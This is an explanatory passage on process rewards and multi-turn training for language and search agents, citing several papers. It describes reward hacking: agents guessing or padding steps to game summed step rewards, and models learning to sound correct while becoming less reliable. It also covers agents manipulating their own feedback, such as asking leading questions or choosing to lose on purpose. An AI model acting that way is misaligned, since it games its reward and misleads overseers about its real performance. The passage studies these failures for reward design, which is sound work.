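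A process reward scores each step. *SmartSearch* (2026) lists three ways to obtain one: exploring what happens after different actions, comparing steps with a reference solution, and using a separate reward model. The first can be very expensive. Estimating the value of 30 steps by continuing eight times from each would take 240 extra runs for a single attempt, and each run may involve many paid searches. *ARBOR* proposes scoring searches with a small set of reusable rubrics instead of labelling each one correct or incorrect, because the quality of a search is often a matter of degree.

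Even accurate scores for each step can produce a bad reward if the developer adds them up carelessly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives log q as a possible reward for each step, where q is the estimated probability that the step is correct. If these rewards are simply summed, an agent gets a higher total reward for guessing the answer in one step with q = 0.90 than for working it out in ten steps with q = 0.98 each.

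| Reward for each step | One-step guess | Ten careful steps |
|---|---|---|
| log q | −0.11 | −0.20 |
| q | 0.90 | 9.80 |

With log q, every step lowers the total, so the guess scores higher. If the reward is q instead, the agent can raise its total by adding unnecessary steps. The constant that made a planner circle caused the same kind of problem. A large reward for a correct final answer helps, but the developer still needs to check whether attempts that are too short or too long get higher totals. The textbook also warns that a model rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

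The evidence on process rewards is mixed. The textbook cites work in which they were highly effective for mathematics, where steps are often clearly right or wrong. But *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the many designs it tried gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes on two datasets. These designs divided the reasoning into steps in several ways and scored the steps with AI judges, fixed rules and measures of the model's uncertainty. A scoring rule that seemed plausible for one type of problem often didn't suit another.

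For search agents, *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes that none of the earlier process-reward methods it reviews had been tested on questions that take dozens of searches to answer. Knowing which steps helped should matter most on these questions. The paper's own method weights steps differently without training a separate reward model for them.

Step scores can also guide an agent after training. The agent proposes several next actions, a reward model scores them, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of step-level reward models for agents that use tools, stresses that this depends on accurate scores. If the reward model has a 5% chance at each step of choosing an action the agent can't recover from, the agent will avoid such actions in only 36% of 20-step tasks and 8% of 50-step tasks. The method is safer when the agent can undo its actions,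 but the developer should still check the final result.

### Training over several turns

A conversation also has many steps, but chat assistants have usually learned from ratings of single replies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that, as far as they know, developers have not yet widely used feedback on several turns in training. Treating each reply as a separate task amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, which leaves out rewards from later turns. Knox and colleagues point out that this makes sense if raters judge by regret. A reply's score is then an advantage, which already accounts for later turns, so the highest-scoring reply is the right choice. This works only if raters can foresee how a reply will affect the conversation.

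Training over many turns can also give a model an incentive to influence the feedback. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their reward while trying to maximise it. In their example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child gets the highest reward by asking the mother. An assistant that learned from its users during a conversation could similarly gain by asking leading questions.

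Preventing the agent from changing the average answer isn't enough. In another example, a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess. The agent normally gets a reward if its side wins, but before the toss it can choose to get the reward if the other side wins instead. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win. But the agent will choose the reversal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the reward should depend only on facts the agent can't influence. A developer can get closer to this by choosing the raters and questions independently of the agent.

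As with robots, a developer should check whether a failing language agent can do the task before blaming the feedback. If it never succeeds in 100 independent attempts, its success rate is probably below 3%, and training will have few good attempts to reinforce even with a better reward. The agent may need demonstrations, better tools or easier tasks first. If some attempts succeed but the reward model ranks them below the failures, the reward is wrong. If the reward model ranks them correctly, the developer can use it to choose among several complete attempts. If this improves results but training doesn't, that suggests a problem with the training method.
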